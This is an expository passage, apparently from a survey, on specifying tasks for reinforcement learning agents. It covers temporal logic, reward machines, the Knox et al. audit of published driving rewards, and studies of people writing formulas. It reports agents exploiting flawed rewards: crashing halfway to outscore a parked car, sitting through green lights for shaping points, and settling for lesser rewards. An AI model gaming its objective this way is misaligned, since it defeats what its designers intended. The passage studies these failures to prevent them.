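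The agents trained on the truncated LTL score did well on several of the simpler tasks but poorly on all three that required visiting three or more places. They used a single neural network that chose each action from the robot's position and fuel, with no record of the places visited. A robot can visit a place and return without such a record by passing the obstacle on one side going out and on the other coming back. On a longer route, it may pass through the same spot twice and need to leave in a different direction each time.

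This comparison shows that memory matters, but it does not show that SPECTRL is better than truncated LTL as Li and colleagues used it. Their controllers could act differently at each time step, but the network in this comparison did not receive the time. In a separate test, both methods learned to move a cart to the right and back without dropping the pole balanced on it, although truncated LTL took longer.

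SPECTRL scores complete trajectories, and Jothimurugan and colleagues trained agents with an algorithm that needs only those scores. *DistSPECTRL* (2022) points out that it is not obvious how to use SPECTRL with common algorithms such as DDPG and PPO.

### The first reward-machine experiments

Reward machines can give rewards at individual steps, so they work with standard step-by-step algorithms. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their algorithm, which updates the agent's estimates for every memory state after each move, so an agent that enters the office while on patrol also learns something about delivering coffee.

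| Environment | Tasks | Trials | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 4 | 30 | 50,000 |
| Grid based on Minecraft | 10 | 3 on each of 10 maps | 1 million |
| Moving coloured balls | 10 | 10 maps | 2 million |

It outperformed the other methods in all three environments. In the office, it quickly learned the best policy for every task, which ordinary Q-learning didn't manage within 50,000 steps. Hierarchical methods, which learn a separate skill for reaching each target, learned quickly but settled on worse policies. Each skill takes the shortest way to its own target, so an agent may go to the nearest coffee machine when another would make the whole trip shorter.

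Because all the competing methods also received the memory state, these experiments show the benefit of reusing experience across memory states but do not test whether having memory helps.

### Reward machines with signal temporal logic

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* tests reward machines whose transitions depend on signal temporal logic formulas. In the first task, an agent has to pick up a key and open a locked door. The researchers trained five agents with the reward machine and five with ordinary PPO on each of seven grid sizes. An agent scores 0 if it fails and close to 1 if it opens the door quickly. The success counts below are inferred from the averages and spreads in the paper, which does not report the counts themselves.

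| Grid size | Average score with the machine | Average score with ordinary PPO | Ordinary agents that opened the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |

All five agents with the machine succeeded at every grid size. The ordinary agents did as badly on the smallest grid as on the largest, so chance probably had a large effect with only five agents per size. The ordinary agents lacked both the memory state and the machine's rewards, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Memory may not have mattered much, because the lock already ensures that the agent gets the key first.

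In the second task, a cart balancing a pole has to move to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 once the cart has reached A, and 10 while it is in B. Some of the ten training runs produced agents that stayed on the left and collected about 800 in total. These agents never learned that moving on to B would have earned more.

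The researchers fixed this by writing a formula that defines being stuck as staying on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ends the run when this formula becomes true. All ten agents then learned the full task and collected about 3,000. This is a convenient way to correct a known problem, but the designer has to identify the problem before writing the formula.

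In the third task, the agent drives on a simulated motorway and should go fast, keep its distance and prefer the right lane. The machine rewards or penalises short events, such as spending ten steps outside the right lane. Changing the penalty for those ten steps changed how often the agents satisfied the right-lane formula, so the designer still had to balance weights.

The researchers evaluated the agent with separate formulas covering 100 steps. This is a useful check because the agent isn't trained on them directly. But the right-lane formula requires only that the car spend about 15 consecutive steps in the right lane at some point. A car could satisfy it while spending most of the trip in other lanes, which isn't what most people mean by preferring the right lane.

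### Learning the automaton from trajectories

If nobody has written the automaton, an agent can try to infer it from the labels and rewards it has seen. If the agent gets no reward for entering the office on one run, but gets a reward of 1 for entering it after visiting the coffee machine on another, it can infer that the automaton needs at least two memory states.

These two trajectories don't determine what the second state means. They also fit a machine that gives a reward when the agent visits the office after any other labelled place, such as the mail room. To rule out that machine, the agent has to visit the mail room and then the office.

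Many algorithms start with a guess at the machine, train the agent, and look for a new machine when a trajectory contradicts the current one. The search can be large. With four memory states and five possible labels, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways to choose the transitions, although many differ only in how they number the states.

This means the agent needs extra training data. It can't learn what leads to success until it has succeeded at least once, and it has no machine yet to provide intermediate rewards. Changing the machine can also make earlier training useless. In the two algorithms described next, the agent discards its policy or action values each time it adopts a new machine.

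Noisy rewards make the search harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 paper, describes a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market without stepping in a trap. The payment varies with the ore's purity and the market price. An algorithm that expects exact rewards treats each variation as evidence of another hidden rule, and in the experiments it tried larger and larger reward machines until it ran out of time.

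Their algorithm instead accepts a machine if every observed reward is within a fixed tolerance of the machine's average reward for that step. They compared it with a method that repeats each contradictory trajectory 20 times and averages the rewards. Over ten runs, their algorithm learned the best policy faster. In a farming task where the crop's condition changes at random, the other method got stuck trying to collect just five samples of the same trajectory. Without noise, all three algorithms did equally well on both tasks.

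The designer has to know the tolerance in advance, and the noise must not hide the differences that matter. If one outcome gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, the tolerance has to be 0.5 to cover the wider range. The algorithm may then treat the two outcomes as the same, although their average rewards could be 0.15 and 0.5. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof that the algorithm eventually learns the best policy.

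Learning the automaton also doesn't remove the need to specify the task. The rewards in these experiments come from a program that has the rule coded into it. Outside a simulator, somebody would have to judge each trajectory or build a system that does.

### Learning what the symbols mean

The methods above still need a labelling function. In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) consider an agent that knows the formula but not what its symbols look like. For example, it may know that it must visit the pickaxe and the gem, in either order, before the door, and must never touch lava. It has to learn what each of these looks like from its observations and rewards.

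Umili and colleagues turn the automaton into a layer of a neural network and train another part of the network to recognise the symbols. They report better results than with recurrent networks and transformers, which have to learn the temporal rule from data. But rewards aren't always enough to identify every symbol. The pickaxe and the gem play the same role in this task, so the network could swap their labels without changing any reward it predicts.

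Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train an agent without giving it either the formula or the labels. A network estimates the probability of each symbol from an observation, and tables of adjustable numbers give the probability of moving between memory states and of receiving each reward. Training adjusts the network and the tables together until they predict the rewards the agent has received. The agent then chooses its actions from its observation and the estimated probability of each memory state.

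Dewidar and Umili tested this on grids where an agent has to visit items, sometimes in a set order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. Over five runs per task, it generally received more reward than a recurrent-network agent trained with the same algorithm. The difference was clearest on tasks with items to avoid, which they attribute to the immediate penalty for touching one. Allowing 30 memory states instead of 5 had little effect.

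The model was given the correct number of symbols, which a designer often wouldn't know. The comparison also measured only the agents' rewards, so it doesn't show whether the learned automaton matches the original formula. An agent could earn high rewards with an automaton that is correct only for the trajectories the agent usually follows.

### When the labels are wrong

Most experiments so far use labels that are always correct and score agents by the same rule used to train them. They therefore test how well agents learn, but can't show whether a formula omits something the designer wanted. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* relaxes the assumption of correct labels by allowing sensor errors.

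Its algorithm, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each memory state. If the sensor gives a 65% chance that the agent is at the coffee machine, the agent assigns a probability of about 65% to having coffee. Prob-IRM also learns the machine from noisy records. It gives more weight to label sequences that occur often and leaves some sequences unexplained if that keeps the machine simple.

The researchers compared Prob-IRM with a recurrent network and with ISA, an earlier algorithm that learns a machine but treats every label as correct. They set sensor accuracy to 100%, 90% or 80%.

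| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at every accuracy | Good with perfect sensors, much worse with noise | Never succeeded consistently |
| Coffee and mail in either order, then office | Solved at every accuracy | Good with perfect sensors, even worse with noise | Failed |
| Places A, B, C and D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, weaker at 80% | Good with perfect sensors, failed with noise | Failed |
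| Red, green and blue balls in order | Solved at every accuracy | Good with perfect sensors, much worse with noise | Learned much more slowly |
| Red ball before green, blue at any time | Solved at every accuracy | Worse with noise | Solved, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue and cyan balls in order | Solved at every accuracy | Failed even with perfect sensors | Made no progress |

Prob-IRM also performed nearly as well as an agent given a correct hand-written reward machine in most of these tests, although it took longer on the office tasks because it had to learn the machine first.

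Some of the comparisons favour Prob-IRM. It received intermediate rewards based on its machine, and the recurrent network did not. These rewards probably don't explain the whole difference, because Prob-IRM did almost as well without them on the first task. ISA's failure with perfect sensors on the last task probably comes from the test set-up, which gave it many contradictory trajectories at once and made its search time out.

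The noise was also fairly limited. In most tests, only the sensor for the first event in the task made errors (in the second task, both the coffee and mail sensors did). The agent also always received a correct signal when it succeeded or failed, which a robot with unreliable cameras may not have.

With 80% sensor accuracy, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did somewhat worse with four and much worse with five. A longer task gives the sensors more chances to make a mistake. If each necessary detection were correct 80% of the time, independently of the others, the sensors would make every necessary detection in 51% of successful runs with three places and 33% with five. False detections would reduce both figures. With four places at this accuracy, searching for the machine took 27% of the total running time on average and up to 75%.

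Treating every uncertain label as true or false can work if the threshold is well chosen. With sensors that were 80% accurate, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but at 0.9 the agent rejected every detection and couldn't learn a machine.

Keeping probabilities has a weakness too, because repeated readings can make the agent overconfident. Suppose the agent reaches the coffee machine and then bumps into a wall for two steps, staying in place and getting the same 65% reading each time. Prob-IRM treats these readings as independent evidence, so the probability of having coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the agent has learned nothing new. The researchers report that this had little effect in their experiments.

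When labels are unreliable, a correct hand-written machine can perform worse than a learned one, a problem that a designer who checks only the formula would miss. In the coffee task, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the hand-written machine when all three relevant sensors were noisy. False detections of coffee and the office gradually raised the hand-written machine's estimate that the task was finished, so some runs ended too early. The learned machine was less sensitive to these errors.

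The researchers also replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on data from 1,000 random runs. The coffee detector averaged 0.94 and the decoration detector only 0.59 on a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, where 1 is a perfect score. Both Prob-IRM and the agent with the correct machine now fell short of the best policy, and Prob-IRM did slightly worse than the other agent.

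Even with perfect labels, a learned reward machine can omit part of the task. Suppose the building's layout forces the agent to pass the coffee machine on its way to the office. Every trajectory that reaches the office then earns the reward, so the simplest reward machine that fits the data rewards reaching the office, with or without coffee. If a designer reuses it in a building with a direct route, it will reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

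## What audits of published driving rewards found

Driving is a reach-avoid task, in which the car must reach its destination without hitting anything. Researchers have published many reward functions for it, which show what designers write in practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023, first posted in 2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. Of the nine rewards they could test in full, seven gave a higher return for driving halfway and crashing than for leaving the car parked.

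### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues started with 19 publications. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, and the other six came from respected venues that focus more on driving. The team picked ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for missing details. These ten are research papers from 2017 to 2020, so the results may not apply to the software in commercial self-driving cars.

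Knox and colleagues applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five reveals a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The reward pays for a driving style, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | The worse of two trips has the higher return | 7 of 9 |
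| Risk tolerance | Driving beats staying parked at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained agents exploit the reward | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
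| Incomplete description | The paper omits, for example, the discount factor or what ends a run | 9 of 10 |

Two of the checks cover nine rewards instead of ten because collisions seem to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

### A crash, a safe trip and a parked car

The checks on preference and risk compare three trips. In one, the car arrives safely, in another, it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third, it never moves. Almost everyone would rank the safe trip first and the crash last.

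The simplest reward in the sample comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about crossing intersections. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps. Without discounting, the returns are

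safe trip: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

The order is right. To find out how much risk this reward tolerates, let p be the probability of a safe trip and suppose that all other trips end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving is therefore the better choice under this reward as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. At that rate, it completes about five crossings of 20 metres for every crash, plus the half crossing that ends in the crash, so it crashes once every 0.11 km.

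Only one other reward has the three trips in the right order. Cai and colleagues (2019) wrote it for driving through crowds, and its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. It breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the speed. The correct figure is about −2,342, and their 1.02 km agrees with it.)

For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues used the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties had 315, or one every 511,000 km. Knox and colleagues divided the teenagers' distance by 37, an estimate of how much drunkenness multiplies the risk, which gives about 3,000 km per crash for a drunk teenager. They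 write that a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would be acceptable under even the most cautious reward, although their own inputs give nearly 3,000 times.

The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are, because the human figures omit crashes that nobody reported to the police and a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than an average kilometre. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

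The break-even point for the intersection reward also depends on the discount factor and the time limit. If a discount factor of 0.99 applies at every step, it becomes about one crash in eight trips. With the 60-second limit that Isele and colleagues used when the car's view was blocked, a parked car loses 3 points, and the break-even point is about one crash in three trips. If the limit were longer than 202 seconds, crashing halfway would score higher than staying parked. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for a car facing a blocked road. If the reward penalizes waiting, a long enough wait brings a larger penalty than driving into the obstacle.

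The other seven rewards fail the simpler check on preference. The table shows five of them.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, starting from human demonstrations | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
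| City driving from camera images | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

The remaining two are for motorway driving and a racing game, and Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards should not apply to the game.

These rewards accumulate as the car drives, and the car keeps what it has accumulated if it crashes. The CARLA reward gives 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage, which the car makes up by driving 0.02 millimetres. In general, if a car gets 1 per metre, loses C in a crash and gets 0 for staying parked, driving scores the same as staying parked when the car averages C metres per crash. To require even the drunk teenager's 3,000 km per crash, C would have to be three million.

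### Why designers keep the penalty small

An agent crashes constantly at the start of training, so if the penalty for crashing is very large, it may learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid this by starting with a reasonably good policy, or by raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. They did not test either suggestion.

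*DriveMind* (2025) compared its method with fourteen others under the same training settings. Agents trained only on penalties barely moved, while a reward for progress and overtaking led to more collisions.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a small collision penalty in *CaRL*. Their reward is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for minor offences such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A crash halfway therefore earns 50 − 1 = 49, compared with 0 for staying parked, so this reward fails the check too. Yet their agent had far fewer collisions than Roach, an earlier agent trained on a more complicated reward. On a standard CARLA benchmark, the CaRL agent scored 0.36 for collisions with vehicles and Roach scored 2.42, where lower is better. The CaRL agent also trained on 30 times as much data, so the reward may not explain all of the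 improvement.

A reward can fail the check and still produce a fairly careful driver, because the check compares driving with not driving, while a competent agent mostly chooses between careful and careless driving. Under the reward of Jaeger and colleagues, an agent that crashes loses the reward for the rest of the route.

That incentive weakens near the destination. Suppose something blocks the road with 5% of the route left. Waiting earns nothing, while squeezing past earns 5 points if it works and loses 1 if the car crashes. Ignoring discounting and minor offences, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds one in six. The audit's comparison therefore still matters whenever the car could wait.

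Knox and colleagues found faults in published reward functions but did not trace any accident to them. Doing so would be hard, because only three of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping reported the agents' returns. In the other five, a reader can't tell whether an agent crashed because its reward favoured crashing or because it had not learned to maximise its reward.

### Shaping, omissions and tuning

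The 13 shaped rewards encouraged habits such as staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking and keeping the steering wheel straight. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the task reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy. The potential-based method of Ng and colleagues, described earlier, would have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same.

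The one mild loophole in the audit came from shaping. Cars in the racing game were rewarded for staying in the middle of the track, and they did so even when a faster line was available. Jaeger and colleagues found a stranger case when they trained agents on Roach's reward function, which gives the car points at every step for driving at the right speed. The right speed at a red light is zero, so some agents learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one.

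Knox and colleagues checked the ten rewards against a list of eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. All ten left out at least one. That standard is demanding for a paper about crossing a single intersection, where wear on the car hardly matters, but Abouelazm and colleagues also found gaps in rewards for more general driving. Nine of the publications they reviewed ignored comfort, and many gave the same penalty for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

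All eight research teams that described their design process had added up several terms and adjusted them by hand until the agent drove acceptably. This probably removed the worst loopholes, because a designer would notice a car driving in circles. But the final weights may suit only the learning algorithm, simulator and training time that the designer used. Trial and error may also explain the small collision penalties. A designer watching an agent learn sees immediately when it refuses to move, but may never see how it weighs a rare and serious risk. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping terms, and for changes that reflect a better understanding of what the task should be.

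### Which faults a formula would have prevented

If the designers had scored each policy by its probability of satisfying the formula ¬collision U destination, the crash halfway and the parked car would both have scored 0, because neither reaches the destination. The seven reversed preferences would have become ties.

If the only choice were between driving and staying parked, the formula would tolerate more risk than the rewards of Isele and Cai, the two that rank the three trips correctly. A parked car never arrives, so a policy with any chance of arriving safely scores higher, even if it crashes on 99 trips out of 100. To prevent this, the designer must add a second requirement, such as a cap on the probability of a collision. Someone still has to choose the cap, but "one crash per 500,000 km" is much easier to compare with human driving than a penalty of 10.

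Knox and colleagues also suggest choosing weights by expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 to everyone involved and deaths are the only cost, driving breaks even at one death per 580,000 trips.

Missing memory does not explain the results on crashes, because eight of the nine rewards end the run after a collision and so do not need a bit to record it. Knox and colleagues point out that a sum of terms may be the wrong form for a reward if success means arriving without a collision. But when a collision ends the run, the reward described earlier, which is given only for arriving, expresses exactly that goal.

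None of the eight checks tests directly for missing memory, but what looks like a missing attribute can be a result of it. A car pulling away after stopping at a stop sign can have the same position and speed as one rolling through. A reward that includes "obey the law" must therefore depend on whether the car stopped.

| Fault | Source | Would a formula have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crashing halfway beats staying parked | Weights | Yes, but the two would tie |
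| The reward tolerates a crash every kilometre | Weights | No, the designer also needs a cap on risk |
| Always stopping halfway counts as much as arriving on half of all trips | Adding up partial progress | Yes |
| The car sits through green lights | Shaping | Yes, unless the designer adds similar shaping to speed up learning |
| The reward ignores comfort | Omission | No, a formula can omit it too |
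| The reward cannot tell a proper stop from a rolling one | Missing memory | Yes, if someone writes the rule |

### Driving rewards since the audit

No later study appears to have repeated all eight checks on a new sample, but some recent papers publish enough detail to redo the crash calculation. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these rewards counted and a parked car earned 0, driving would score as well as staying parked even if five trips in seven ended in a collision with a vehicle, or five in eight in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. The paper's method also controls risk separately, so the reward may not be its only safeguard.

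In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) add 0.25 to the reward for each waypoint and subtract C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. Even with C at its maximum of 1, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second loses only 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. On these two terms alone, a car that crashes at that speed after its ninth waypoint scores higher than one that stays parked. However, Sisask et al. deliberately vary C between 0 and 1 to fill the simulator with different kinds of drivers, so a low value does not reflect their view of acceptable risk. When C is below 0.5, the run continues after a collision with a vehicle, so checking whether the car arrived without a collision requires the extra bit of memory.

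Better rewards seem to help. In the densest traffic tested in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward that accounted for risk reduced the collision rate to 38.8%, from about 62% with two simpler versions. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable on a road. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that researchers still usually combine all their objectives into one number and test only a few hand-written versions.

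### Traffic rules in temporal logic

According to Abouelazm and colleagues, most driving rewards that include traffic rules cover only basic ones, such as staying in the lane and obeying the speed limit. A Markov reward can check both from the current state. Many other rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule might require drivers to keep a safe distance, but allow three seconds to restore it after another car cuts in. With past-looking operators, this becomes

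G (too close → once≤3s cut-in),

where "once≤3s" means "at some point in the last three seconds". The automaton has to track the time since the last cut-in. A reward that penalised every moment of being too close would punish the car for another driver's manoeuvre.

Researchers have already formalised whole groups of traffic rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites temporal-logic versions of the rules for motorways and intersections. The survey *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes planners that enforce such rules while optimising for efficiency. It also describes TR2MTL, which uses language models to translate written traffic rules into formulas.

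Designers can also use these tools to check a reward before training begins. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as an automaton with separate totals for safety, comfort and progress, which software examines together with a model of the vehicle. The software checks, among other properties, whether other rewards can make up for the safety reward lost in a collision, which is close to what Knox and colleagues calculated by hand. If a property fails, the software returns an example that shows where the problem is.

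Traffic rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid a child, and a formula that requires the car to obey every rule at all times would count both crossing the line and hitting the child as failures. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) handles such conflicts by minimising violations in order of priority. The designer has to rank the rules, but no longer has to decide how many crossed lines are as bad as one collision.

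## Studies of people and language models writing rewards and formulas

A correctly written formula would have prevented several of the faults in published driving rewards. But in studies, people often made mistakes when writing formulas, even in exercises as simple as three coloured lights on a panel. They also often made mistakes when designing rewards for a small grid world.

### A reward made of four numbers

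In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent. Seventeen were doctoral students, and all 30 had either used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

The agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to go back to the water. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

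Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise their choices before submitting. The task needs no memory. A reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, expresses it exactly. All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but all but one participant added shaping.

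Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its score with the best possible one. Of the 30 rewards, 25 gave the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53%, had misstated the task.

One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
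|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This reward ranks the four situations sensibly, but the best policy under it is to stay at the water and never eat. In a 4 by 4 grid, the walls can put the food nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty, eats for about ten steps until it is thirsty, and walks back. Ignoring discounting, it earns about 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that keeps drinking earns about 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time.

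Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main reason for the misstated tasks. The same oversight explains the agent that hovers near its goal to collect shaping rewards. None of the mistakes in this study came from missing memory.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

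Booth and colleagues also checked whether participants had overfitted their rewards, that is, tuned them to one algorithm or group of settings. They looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored about 138,000 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it.

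The criterion for "clearly better" was fairly loose. The earlier reward had to lead by 20,000 points over 5,000 training runs with at least one of the three algorithms. That is an average of four extra steps without hunger per 200-step run. The 15 people were also only half of the participants.

An experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did on the real task, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement must come from rewards that misstate the task, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under such a reward. But correlations were also low when they kept only 107 participant-written rewards that worked in easy layouts. Between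 pairs of algorithms, these correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

These results come from a single grid world, but designing rewards by trial and error is widespread. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way, as had every team that described its process in the audit of driving rewards.

### Translating between English and LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) started the study *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist explain LTL incorrectly at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed the mistake.

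The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a logic course wrote translation questions and answered one another's. The researchers picked the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings and used them in three further rounds. The table shows the share of wrong translations.

| Participants | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
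| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Every group made the most errors when writing formulas. Participants found it much easier to judge whether a given trajectory satisfied a formula. The errors listed in the paper make up about 12% of answers from the 2021 students, 3% from the researchers and 14% from the 2022 students.

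These rates don't measure how often people get an ordinary specification wrong, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. In the 2021 student round, 18 of about 134 wrong formulas were correct under another reasonable reading of the English. On the other hand, the formulas described only a panel of three lights or a toy locomotive, and specifications for real robots are usually longer.

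The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out G, "always". Another was to treat F, "eventually", as if it referred to the first time something happens. The table shows an example of each, with a trajectory in the last column that the mistaken formula accepts and the correct one rejects.

| Instruction | Correct formula | Mistaken formula | Trajectory that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
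| Whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after | G (red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) | red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red) | {}, {red}, {red}, {red}, … |
| Red is on at exactly one step | ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red) | F (red ∧ X G ¬red) | {red}, {}, {red}, {}, {}, … |

Without G, the first formula applies only to the first step, when red is off, so it is true whatever happens later. The mistaken formula in the second row requires some red step with no red after it, but doesn't restrict the steps before it. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If the owner of the party robot described earlier wrote "exactly one drink" this way, the robot could serve a guest any number of drinks, as long as it eventually stopped.

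Many people also misread "until". About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought at some point that p U q could be true even if q never happened. Someone who thinks this would believe that ¬lava U goal allows a robot to stay parked forever.

Even specialists make mistakes with these formulas. Greenman and colleagues describe (G red) U ¬red as a formula that no trajectory can satisfy, but it is true whenever red is off at the first step, because that satisfies "until" immediately.

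### Experts and beginners

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested more groups in a 2024 follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Two classes at a British university, who had attended lectures on LTL and its finite-trace version, made errors in 21% and 25% of the formulas they wrote. Students on an American embedded-systems course got 66% wrong after only reading the textbook, and 63% wrong on a harder set of questions after a lecture.

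Attendees at a research symposium on finite-trajectory logics got 34% wrong, more than the British students, though probably not because the experts understood the logic less well. The students answered the questions as homework soon after a lecture. Greenman and colleagues gave the symposium attendees a brief introduction that did not explain the finite version, and 15 minutes to answer, though many finished later.

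The "exactly one step" mistake appeared again, this time from 14 people, including some at the symposium. Beginners also had trouble with X. When asked to write that red can't stay on for three steps in a row, several wrote G ¬(X X X red). They apparently thought three Xs covered three consecutive steps, but X X X red refers only to the step three steps ahead. Their formula therefore forbids red at every step from the fourth onwards, even for a single step. A correct version is G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red).

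The difference between finite and infinite trajectories also caused confusion. Six answers translated "green is on in the final state" into the ordinary LTL formula F G green. The right answer was that ordinary LTL can't express this instruction, because it describes infinite trajectories, which have no final state. A designer who confuses the finite and infinite versions of LTL could write a formula that is correct in one and use it with software that interprets it in the other.

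### Judging what a specification allows

Designers also have to work out what a specification allows an agent to do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people do this with a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by bringing a flag home without running into red players, who never move. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

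A specification can look right and still fail this test. For example, F flag ∧ F home includes both places, but a player who starts at home satisfies it by walking to the flag and staying there.

The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases, deciding whether the specification was valid, was impossible to satisfy, or allowed blue to lose. The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

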